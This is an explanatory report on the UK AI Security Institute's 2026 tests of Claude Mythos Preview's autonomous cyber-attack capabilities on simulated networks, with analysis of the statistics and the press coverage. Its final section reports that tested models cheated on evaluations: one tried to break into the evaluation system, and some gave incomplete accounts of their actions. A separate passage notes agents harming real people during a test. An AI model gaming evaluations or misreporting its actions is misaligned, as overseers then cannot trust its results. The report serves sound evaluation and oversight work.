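# The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities

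## What did the UK government test, and why?

The American company Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It released the model only to selected organisations, mainly because the model was skilled at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the UK government, tested how far the model could get in simulated cyberattacks and published results in April and May 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

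Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, like those behind ordinary chatbots. It can also work as an agent. Software passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. This can go on for hours without a human stepping in, so it makes sense to test a language model on a whole attack as well as on questions about hacking.

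### AISI and the NCSC

The UK launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to AISI, it began as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said the team works on "serious AI risks with security implications", including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

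AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology during both rounds of testing. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap that department, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Responsibility for AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to the government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

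AISI measures what AI models can do and reports its findings to governments. Advice to businesses mostly comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cybersecurity. AISI's May report on Mythos Preview, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, describes this division of labour. Shortly before the first Mythos Preview results, the two bodies also published a joint post on how defenders could use AI to harden systems, spot intrusions and respond to them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced that post.

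AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023, and it has had to keep replacing its tests with harder ones as models improved. It first questioned models in a chat window, then gave them self-contained hacking puzzles, and later built simulated attacks on whole networks. According to AISI's April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

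### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

Anthropic's claims concern two easily confused skills, finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, such as a video player that fails to check the size of the files it opens. An exploit uses that weakness, such as a video file that makes the player crash or run an intruder's code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) stresses that an attacker needs both. A model may be much better at one skill than the other.

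In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

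*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in writing exploits for flaws that the Firefox browser's developers had already fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the team re-ran the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make the model better at repairing flaws.

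Because of that double use, Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have models of similar ability. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners may use the model only for cybersecurity work, according to its system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes alongside a new model. By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

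Anthropic did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview. It wanted to eventually offer models of the same class widely, but said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block dangerous uses. For example, a filter could stop a model from helping a user break into a power company's network.

### Why an outside test mattered

All of these figures came from Anthropic, which makes and sells the model, and some could not be checked at the time. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues wrote, so publishing the details would have given them to attackers. The team conceded that this made some claims "difficult to verify". For some of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, which is a digital fingerprint of a document that stays secret for now. Once the document is released, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic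 had the finding in April, but readers in April could not use the hash to judge whether the flaw was serious. The evidence for severity, which is decent but not independent, came from security contractors hired by Anthropic, who reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

Anthropic also had an incentive to exaggerate, since a model too dangerous to release is good advertising, and sceptics accused it of doing so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the jump in the model's ability to write exploits was real. It was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities, because Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search.

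AISI had run its tests on models from several companies over several years, so it could compare Mythos Preview with competitors on the same tasks, which Anthropic could not. It could also add evidence about longer attacks. Anthropic's headline evidence was about flaws in individual programs, but breaking into an organisation usually means linking many steps across several machines, and some of those steps have little to do with discovering new flaws. AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can keep such a sequence going.

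AISI therefore did not audit Anthropic's list of zero-days, and its results neither confirm nor refute the count. The law firm Stephenson Harwood judged in *That Mythos moment* that AISI had confirmed "some of the substance" behind Anthropic's claims, which seems about right. The firm also credited AISI's report with debunking extreme fears, but AISI did not go that far. It wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

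AISI's independence is limited because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI was able to test Mythos Preview because Anthropic agreed. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly declined to give AISI a later model, Mythos 5.1, before release, although similar US organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

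### The two reports

AISI used two kinds of test. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security puzzle in which the model must retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, to prove that its attack worked. For example, it might have to get past a faulty login page on a small website. AISI's set of these puzzles, the narrow cyber suite, has four levels of difficulty. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must link many steps to reach a goal. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an attack on an industrial control system.

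Each attempt has a token budget, which limits how much text the model can process before the attempt ends. Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. A model that fails might have succeeded with a larger budget.

The results also refer to checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Developers save many of them during training, and a later one can be noticeably more capable under the same product name. AISI reported on two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, the first in April and a newer one in May. Epoch AI calls the newer one the "April" version because Project Glasswing members received it on 7 April, even though AISI reported on it in May.

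- April 2026: AISI reported that the first checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.
- 13 May 2026: AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### Capability and behaviour in use

AISI told the model to attack. Its April report describes Mythos Preview as "explicitly directed and given network access to do so". On the ranges, the model also started from inside the network. The results therefore bear specifically on how far the model would get on its own if an attacker used it after gaining a foothold in a network.

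A high score on a cyber range is no evidence that the model would attack anything without such an instruction. AISI studies that kind of behaviour with other tests, such as those it published in April 2026 on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. But an instruction to solve a hacking exercise can lead a capable model to act well outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test with open internet access in which agents took unrequested harmful actions against real people and organisations. Most of those actions came from Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, so the episode is not evidence about Mythos Preview.

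The scores also do not measure what a member of the public could do, because the public never had access to Mythos Preview. AISI has also said that its standard practice in cyber testing was to switch off the developers' cyber filters to find the most a model can do, and that these conditions do not match public versions. The first Mythos-class model for general use, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026 with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). What someone can do with that model depends on how well the safeguards hold, which The Last Ones does not test.

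Restricted access offers only temporary reassurance, however, because open-weight models may soon have similar capabilities. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce its output. When a developer publishes them, as the makers of DeepSeek V4-Pro did, anyone can download the model, run it and modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing a model that few people can use therefore also helps show what many more people may soon be able to do.

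## How do AISI's cyber tests work?

AISI's narrow cyber suite tests hacking skills one at a time, and its cyber ranges test whether a model can combine them. In both, the model works alone and software checks the result, so the score does not depend on a human judge's impression of the attack.

### The narrow cyber suite

The suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026, according to two articles on AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5: The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tasks earn no partial credit, because the flag is either right or wrong.

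The tasks cover several branches of hacking:

- **Reverse engineering:** working out what a program does without seeing its source code.
- **Web exploitation:** attacking a website or the software behind it.
- **Cryptography:** getting around encryption that someone has designed or used badly.
- **Vulnerability research and exploitation:** finding flaws in software and building exploits for them.

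AISI built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. Some tasks involve unpacking malware with disguised code. Others involve memory flaws, which let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access.

AISI grades a task's difficulty by how much experience a human would need to complete it. The table gives the thresholds from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The task counts are for a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons with older models. The token budgets are those AISI used for Mythos Preview in April.

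| Level | Human experience needed | Tasks in the subset | Token budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years | 25 | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | 50 million |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 | 50 million |

The full suite had grown to 96 tasks by July, and it probably has more than eight at expert level. The Decoder reports expert-level averages of 71.4%, 68.6%, 52.4% and 48.6% for four models. Each average is consistent with 105 attempts, which would be 21 tasks tried five times each. If that is right, each task accounts for almost five percentage points, and small gaps between models at this level mean little.

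The levels are approximate. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equated apprentice level with less than one year of experience, whereas the July post put it at one to three years. Years of human experience are also an awkward measure of a language model's ability because, as AISI acknowledged in May, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

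Mythos Preview had five attempts at each task, like the other recent models. On the two easier levels, AISI had given older models ten attempts with the same cap of 2.5 million tokens, so its chart for those levels goes back to models from November 2022. The larger budget for the two harder levels lets a model keep working on tasks it would solve only late in an attempt. It is also affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the maximum below $60.

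A model's score at each level is its average success rate over all tasks and attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors are at AISI, separates two things that this average combines. It uses "reach" for the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, and "reliability" for how often the model succeeds on those tasks. A model that averages 60% on ten tasks might solve six of them every time and the other four never, or it might solve all ten in three attempts out of five. An attacker who can try again would much prefer the model with the wider reach, because five independent attempts at 60% each give a 99% chance of at least one success, while no number of attempts helps with a task that the model cannot do. On the cyber tasks, newer models had improved on both measures.

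### The Last Ones

The simulated company's network has about 20 hosts (computers and servers) spread over four subnets. A subnet is a section of a network, often partly closed off from the rest, so an intruder who controls a computer in one subnet may not be able to reach the others directly. The model starts inside the network but has no passwords or keys to log in to anything else. Its goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database.

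AISI groups the 32 steps between the start and the database into nine milestones. McFadyen and colleagues list the stages in general terms: the model has to survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine, take apart software to learn how it works, and establish further access. Most of this resembles the tasks in the narrow suite. The hard part is that the steps depend on one another. For example, a password from one machine is useful only if the model retains it and later recognises where to use it.

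AISI estimates that the task would take a human expert 20 hours. This measures the size of the task, not how long the model took, because the model's limit is set in tokens rather than hours.

Experts built the network and arranged its weaknesses into a chain, so there is a way through. A real intruder may spend days on a network that has no usable weakness. The range also has no active defences, which makes it easier to attack than many real networks.

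Every attempt is on the same simulated company. McFadyen and colleagues count The Last Ones as a single task, compared with 71 in the part of the narrow suite they used. Ten attempts therefore give some idea of how reliably a model can beat this network, but much less of how it would do on a different one. When AISI compared open-weight and closed models in July, it likewise treated the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow suite because it had fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

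### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower has seven steps. Its target is an industrial control system, a computer system that runs pumps, valves and other machinery. Security specialists call such systems operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from information technology (IT), such as an office's file servers and email. The model has to go through IT systems to reach the control system. As in The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending.

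The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, but failed Cooling Tower, which has seven. AISI reported that the model got stuck in Cooling Tower's IT sections, and pointed out that the failure was therefore not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Steps also vary in difficulty, because the designers of a range decide where each one begins and ends. A step might be a quick look around or a long piece of reverse engineering. The estimated human time would be a better basis for comparing the ranges, but AISI's April and May posts give an estimate only for The Last Ones.

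### How a language model operates a computer

A scaffold is the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the output. McFadyen and colleagues report that the scaffold for The Last Ones was a standard "ReAct" agent, a name that combines "reasoning" and "acting". AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents how such an agent works in Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing models. The settings in the cyber tests may have differed from the documented defaults, but the basic loop goes like this:

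1. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, including the goal and the tools it may use.
2. The model writes out some reasoning about the situation and then a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command on a computer in the simulated network and returns the output, such as a list of files or an error message.
4. The model reads the output and chooses its next command. This can happen hundreds of times.
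5. If the model stops issuing commands, the scaffold sends a stock message telling it to carry on, or to submit its answer if it has finished.
6. The attempt ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its token budget.

The model gets mostly the same tools that human security testers use. In The Last Ones, it had the tools in Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testing, plus some other cyber-specific software. The network's 20 or so hosts exist as software on AISI's machines, so AISI can give each attempt a fresh copy of the same network.

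The test also shows the model whether it has completed the task, but not whether it is getting closer. This seems a small advantage, because a real intruder who has copied a database generally knows it, and a flag is too long and arbitrary to guess. McFadyen and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback is most realistic where something outside the model can already check the work, for instance by running code. Hacking fits that description better than, say, medical advice does.

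The most text a model can take in at once is its context window. The smallest window among the models in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment was 200,000 tokens, but the commands and output of a long attack can add up to far more. AISI therefore uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with something shorter. AISI's *Compaction* describes several ways to do this, including having a model summarise the history under headings such as the current state, important discoveries and next steps. The original instructions stay in place, and the attempt continues from the summary.

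Compaction keeps the attempt going, but a bad summary can ruin it. The model may have to find a password again because the summary left it out, or retry an approach because the summary didn't record that it had failed. Completing a range therefore partly tests note-taking, a skill that has little to do with hacking but matters in any long project.

The budget of 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges covers both the text the model writes and the text it reads. The model rereads the current history each time it chooses a command, so if that history averages 100,000 tokens, the budget is enough for about 1,000 commands. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. AISI's July post put the price of a full 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, Anthropic's earlier models, at roughly $85, which is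 much less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

AISI deliberately keeps the scaffold simple. This makes models easier to compare, but the published scores probably understate what a determined attacker could get out of them. AISI measured this effect in 2025 by spending two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, including rewriting the instructions and upgrading the tools. The success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. The gain might be smaller for a newer model that needs less help, or larger on a range, where planning matters more.

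### Completions and average steps

For a range, AISI reports how many attempts completed the whole range, such as 3 out of 10, and the average number of steps the model completed across all attempts, including those that failed. In April, the first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones.

The number of completions is easy to understand, but it leaves out how far the failed attempts got. An attempt that stalls at step 31 counts the same as one that stalls at step 1. This matters because an attacker who steals credentials and takes over several machines has caused a serious breach, even without reaching the main database.

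The average reflects partial progress, but very different outcomes can produce the same average. An average of 22 could mean that all ten attempts stopped at step 22 and the model never completed the chain. Here, three attempts completed it, accounting for 96 of about 220 total steps. That leaves about 124 steps for the seven failed attempts, an average of about 18 each, or a little over half the chain. The shaded range in AISI's charts shows how far apart the best and worst attempts were, but not how many attempts ended at each step.

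The average also counts every step equally, whether it is a routine look around the network or the theft of the data. AISI marks the nine milestones as lines on its charts, so a reader can see roughly which stage a model reached as well as the number of steps.

Both scores, like the flags in the narrow suite, are valid only if the model earned them by legitimate means. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic check can confirm that a flag is correct, but not how the model obtained it. A model that found the flag in a file the designers had forgotten to delete would get the same credit as one that broke in. Someone has to read the record of the attempt to tell these cases apart.

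### What a completion rate implies about each step

Completing 3 attempts out of 10 may sound unreliable, but a chain of 32 steps leaves little room for error. To see how little, suppose that every step is equally hard and that success at one step has no effect on the chance of success at another. If the model gets past each step with probability *p*, it completes the whole range with probability *p* multiplied by itself 32 times, or *p*³². A completion rate of 30% then gives

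*p*³² = 0.30, so *p* = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963.

The model would succeed at about 96% of the steps it attempted. For the newer checkpoint, which completed 6 of 10 attempts, the same calculation gives 0.60^(1/32) ≈ 0.984, or about 98%. On these assumptions, the completion rate doubles when the failure rate per step falls from just 3.7% to 1.6%. A model that succeeded at 90% of steps would complete the range about 3% of the time, and probably not once in ten attempts. Steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough if only completions are counted.

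These assumptions are wrong, though, as Cooling Tower shows most clearly. If all steps were equally hard, the first checkpoint, with 96% reliability per step, would complete the seven-step range 77% of the time, and the newer one, with 98.4%, would complete it 89% of the time. In fact, the first checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. At least one of the seven steps must be much harder than a typical step in The Last Ones.

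Difficulty also varies within a range. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11, then stalled. AISI's December 2025 report describes a range with nine flags, each with its own difficulty rating. AISI tested models on the first three flags separately, so that a model that failed one could still try the next. Models got better at capturing the easiest of the three, but success rates on the other two stayed low.

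A model could complete the range 30% of the time because it often fails at one hard step, or because it has a small chance of failing at each of the 32 steps. If it always got past 31 steps and got past the remaining one, slightly after the middle, 30% of the time, it would average about 22 steps, which is what AISI measured for the first checkpoint. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model with the same completion rate would average only about 18. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, and there are probably several hard steps rather than one. A model whose failures cluster at one obstacle could go from 30% to nearly 100% by gaining a single skill, while a model whose failures are spread evenly would have to become more reliable at every step.

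Real steps also depend on one another. A model that surveys the network carelessly at the start may miss a machine it needs much later. All the steps draw on the same token budget, so an attempt that uses 60 million tokens on the early stages has less left for the rest. The model can retry, so the 96% is the chance of eventually getting past a step, perhaps after dozens of failed commands, not the share of commands that work.

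Retrying has limits, however. McFadyen and colleagues plotted the newer checkpoint's average progress on The Last Ones against tokens used, and the curve levelled off below 32 steps before the budget ran out. This suggests that some attempts were stuck and that a few million more tokens would not have helped. AISI's progress charts don't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step, lost track of a long plan, or stalled for some other reason.

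## What did the April 2026 tests find?

AISI published its first results on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic's announcement. It was then the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI described the results, which are for the first checkpoint, as "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks, and the figures support that distinction.

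### The narrow suite

Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert-level tasks was the highest yet, after rates had begun to rise only about a year earlier. Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks, "which no AI had done before now". No earlier AI had scored that high, but AI had completed expert-level tasks before.

If the suite had 21 expert tasks in April, as later scores suggest, the 73% score means 77 successes in 105 attempts, and its margin of error is probably between about 8 and 19 percentage points either way. The margin depends on how similar the results of the five attempts at each task were. If the attempts were independent, a different set of similar tasks could easily have moved the score by about 8 points. If the model always solved some tasks and always failed the others, there would in effect be only 21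 results, and the margin would be about 19 points. AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5 put Mythos Preview at 68.6%, which is well within the margin.

Mythos Preview had little or no lead on the easier levels. AISI published those scores only as charts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* estimates from the charts that the model scored about 95% on technical non-expert tasks and 85% on apprentice tasks, which put it in the same top group as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. When several models solve nearly every task at a level, the gaps between them depend on a handful of attempts, and even a much stronger model can't score much higher.

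The Decoder read the model's score on practitioner tasks as about 93%, which is higher than its score on the supposedly easier apprentice tasks. This is probably because apprentice attempts had only a twentieth of the token budget, so some may have ended before the model was finished. The differences among the four scores therefore don't reflect difficulty alone. The drop from 93% to 73% is easier to interpret because the budget was the same at both levels.

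### The Last Ones

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16.

About 70% of Mythos Preview's six-step average lead over Opus 4.6 came from the last 14 or so steps of its three successful attempts. Its seven unfinished attempts averaged only about 18 steps, compared with about 16 across all of Opus 4.6's attempts. If the three successful attempts had also stopped at around step 18, the lead would have been a little under two steps.

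This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos Preview, because it leaves out the model's three best attempts but keeps the best ones by Opus 4.6. Removing those too would lower the older model's average and widen the gap. Because of rounding, the average for Mythos Preview's unfinished attempts could be anywhere from 17 to 18.4 steps. Still, the gap between typical attempts was probably smaller than the gap between the headline averages. Unlike Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview sometimes reached the end, which is arguably the more important difference for a defender because the later steps lead to the protected database.

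Mythos Preview's three completions in ten attempts are compatible with a long-run completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts at the full budget of 100 million tokens and completed none. If the two models were equally likely to finish, and three of their twenty attempts did so, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The completions alone are therefore only modest evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, although its higher average also supports that conclusion.

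The evidence for Mythos Preview's lead is stronger when all the other models are included. GPT-5.4 had ten full-budget attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had five each. Together with Opus 4.6, that makes 40 attempts with no completions. If every model had the same chance of success, the probability that all three completions would come from Mythos Preview is less than 1%. Most of the other models were older, though, so the comparison favors Mythos Preview. AISI also tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, but stopped them at 10 million tokens, well below the 30 million that every completion has needed.

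All nine models on AISI's chart come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so "first" means first among the models AISI had tried. The claim is still meaningful because those two companies had some of the strongest models at the time. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger budget, as its average was still rising at the limit.

### Cooling Tower

The model failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI's warning not to read this as weakness at attacking industrial equipment seems right, because the failure leaves the model's skill with industrial systems almost entirely unmeasured. For the same reason, the result is not reassuring about power plants and factories.

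The failure bears on Mythos Preview's skill with ordinary IT systems. The same checkpoint could complete The Last Ones, which is also an IT network, but it got stuck on this second network, even though both were undefended and access was already provided. Success on one simulated company therefore didn't carry over to another environment that called for broadly similar skills, which is a reason for caution in generalising from The Last Ones to small company networks at large.

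Quinn went further and took the failure as a sign that the model lacked some of the exploitation skills needed in complex networks. It may have, but AISI's post doesn't give the cause. The post also omits how many attempts the model had and how many of the seven steps it completed, so readers can't tell how close it came to succeeding. The newer checkpoint later completed the range.

### What AISI concluded

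AISI limited its conclusion to what the test resembled. It judged Mythos Preview to be "at least capable" of autonomously attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. Almost every word of this matches a feature of The Last Ones:

- "Small" fits a network of about 20 hosts. A large company may have thousands, and finding the few that matter could be a different kind of problem.
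- "Weakly defended" reflects the lack of active defences. AISI adds that the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so it had no need to be quiet.
- "Vulnerable" reflects the chain of weaknesses that the designers had put there.
- The condition about access leaves out the first stage of many attacks, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password.

The phrase "at least" makes the conclusion a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI left open how much more the model could do, and said it could not tell whether the model would be able to attack well-defended systems.

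AISI's conclusion is also about what Mythos Preview can do, not how often it succeeds. The model failed in seven of ten attempts on The Last Ones and got stuck on Cooling Tower, even though both networks were weakly defended and vulnerable. So the conclusion does not mean that it can take over every small, neglected network it is given access to. AISI generalised from one simulated company to "systems" in the plural, which is reasonable for a claim that such attacks are possible, but one simulation is weak evidence of how many real companies would be compromised.

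### How the press reported it

The best reports included these limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quoted the conclusion in full and mentioned the lack of defenders in the tests and the uncertainty about well-defended systems. The Decoder put "weakly defended" in its headline, which is all that many readers would have read.

Other outlets made the finding sound bigger. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but AISI's post doesn't contain the word. The article said that AISI had given the model instructions and access in a controlled setting. It didn't mention that the model failed on Cooling Tower or that the tests had no defenders, so a reader could easily picture the target as a company with a working security team.

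Other writers also added claims about speed, though AISI's April post has no timings for the model. The New York Times reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the 32-step attack "much more quickly" than the 20 hours a skilled human would need. Quinn wrote that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws much faster than a human. Both claims may well be true, since language models write commands far faster than people do. However, the New York Times did not give a success rate, and a model that fails most of the time may need several attempts, which would cancel some of the time saved.

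Some reports were more reassuring than the tests justified. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* opened with the claim that AISI had found the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested it on any hardened network. The article later correctly quoted AISI's statement that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack such networks, so the opening looks like a summarising error.

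Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* made a milder version of this mistake when it judged that independent evaluations showed a danger that was real but "more bounded than the company has implied". AISI's tests support "real" but not "bounded", because they establish only a minimum for what the model can do. Since the range had no defences, the tests leave open whether the model would succeed against harder targets.

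The same article quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, who compared the result to a forward scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The comparison makes the absence of defenders clear and probably helped more readers than any list of caveats, but it makes the task sound easier than it was. Even without defenders, the other models had failed in all 40 of their full-budget attempts. Finding a way through the long chain of steps was difficult in itself, and defenders would have added to that difficulty.

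### Did cheating inflate the 73%?

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to get to the flag by breaking the rules of the task. This finding might have undermined the 73% figure, which the press had accepted because there was little reason to doubt it in April.

AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule in order to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task was not meant to allow. Looking up a published solution online, for example, would be cheating. Because the tasks all involve hacking, the test is whether the model stayed within the permitted targets and methods. Calling an action cheating does not imply that the model meant to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. AISI had not prompted any of them to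 cheat.

AISI used another language model to find such cases. This monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the tested model's reasoning where available, and marked any action that looked like cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by checking it against examples that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

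The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the analysis covered five models, with 475 runs each. The table's rates and its count of 67 runs for GPT-5.4 come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The other counts are calculated from the rates.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Share of 475 runs |
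|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 37 | 7.8% |

Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is only about six runs and could easily be luck. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap to GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that differences in training matter more.

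The number 475 matches five attempts at each of the 95 tasks in the narrow suite in spring 2026, so AISI's analysis probably covers one full pass through the suite. That would make it directly relevant to the 73% scored in April. But it may not cover the same runs, because AISI doesn't specify which checkpoint of Mythos Preview it used, and that score is from the first.

Not every attempt to cheat produced a flag. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, so no model could solve it. A model that AISI doesn't name tried so persistently to get into the evaluation system that it set off a security alert, but it failed to get in. It is unknown how many of the other attempts produced a flag. AISI reports that people review the records behind all its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge "no model has successfully cheated (i.e. not been caught)" in those results.

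The part in brackets matters because "successfully" here means without being caught. The statement therefore allows for runs in which a model obtained a flag improperly and a reviewer noticed. AISI doesn't explain whether it would count such a run as a failure, discard it or repeat it, but the statement implies that AISI would not knowingly count it as solved. The statement cannot rule out cheating that nobody noticed, and AISI concedes that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

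When AISI asked models about their actions, their answers did not reliably disclose the prohibited action and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left it out. People and monitoring software therefore have to read through long records to check the results, which AISI says is slow.

Mythos Preview's attempts to cheat could have made its score on expert tasks too high or too low. If it tried to cheat as often on these tasks as in the suite as a whole, it did so in roughly 8 of 105 attempts. If all eight produced a flag and AISI wrongly counted them as successes, the corrected score would be 69 out of 105, or 66%. At the other extreme, if reviewers marked all eight as failures but the model could have solved every one of those tasks legitimately, its score without cheating would have been 81%.

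Cheating might be more common on expert tasks, because a model is more likely to get stuck on them and try something else, but AISI gives no breakdown by difficulty level. If the rate on expert tasks were twice the average, the most pessimistic score would be about 58%, which is still high for tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The score would be that low only if every attempt to cheat had worked and every reviewer had missed it, which is very unlikely because AISI was looking for cheating.

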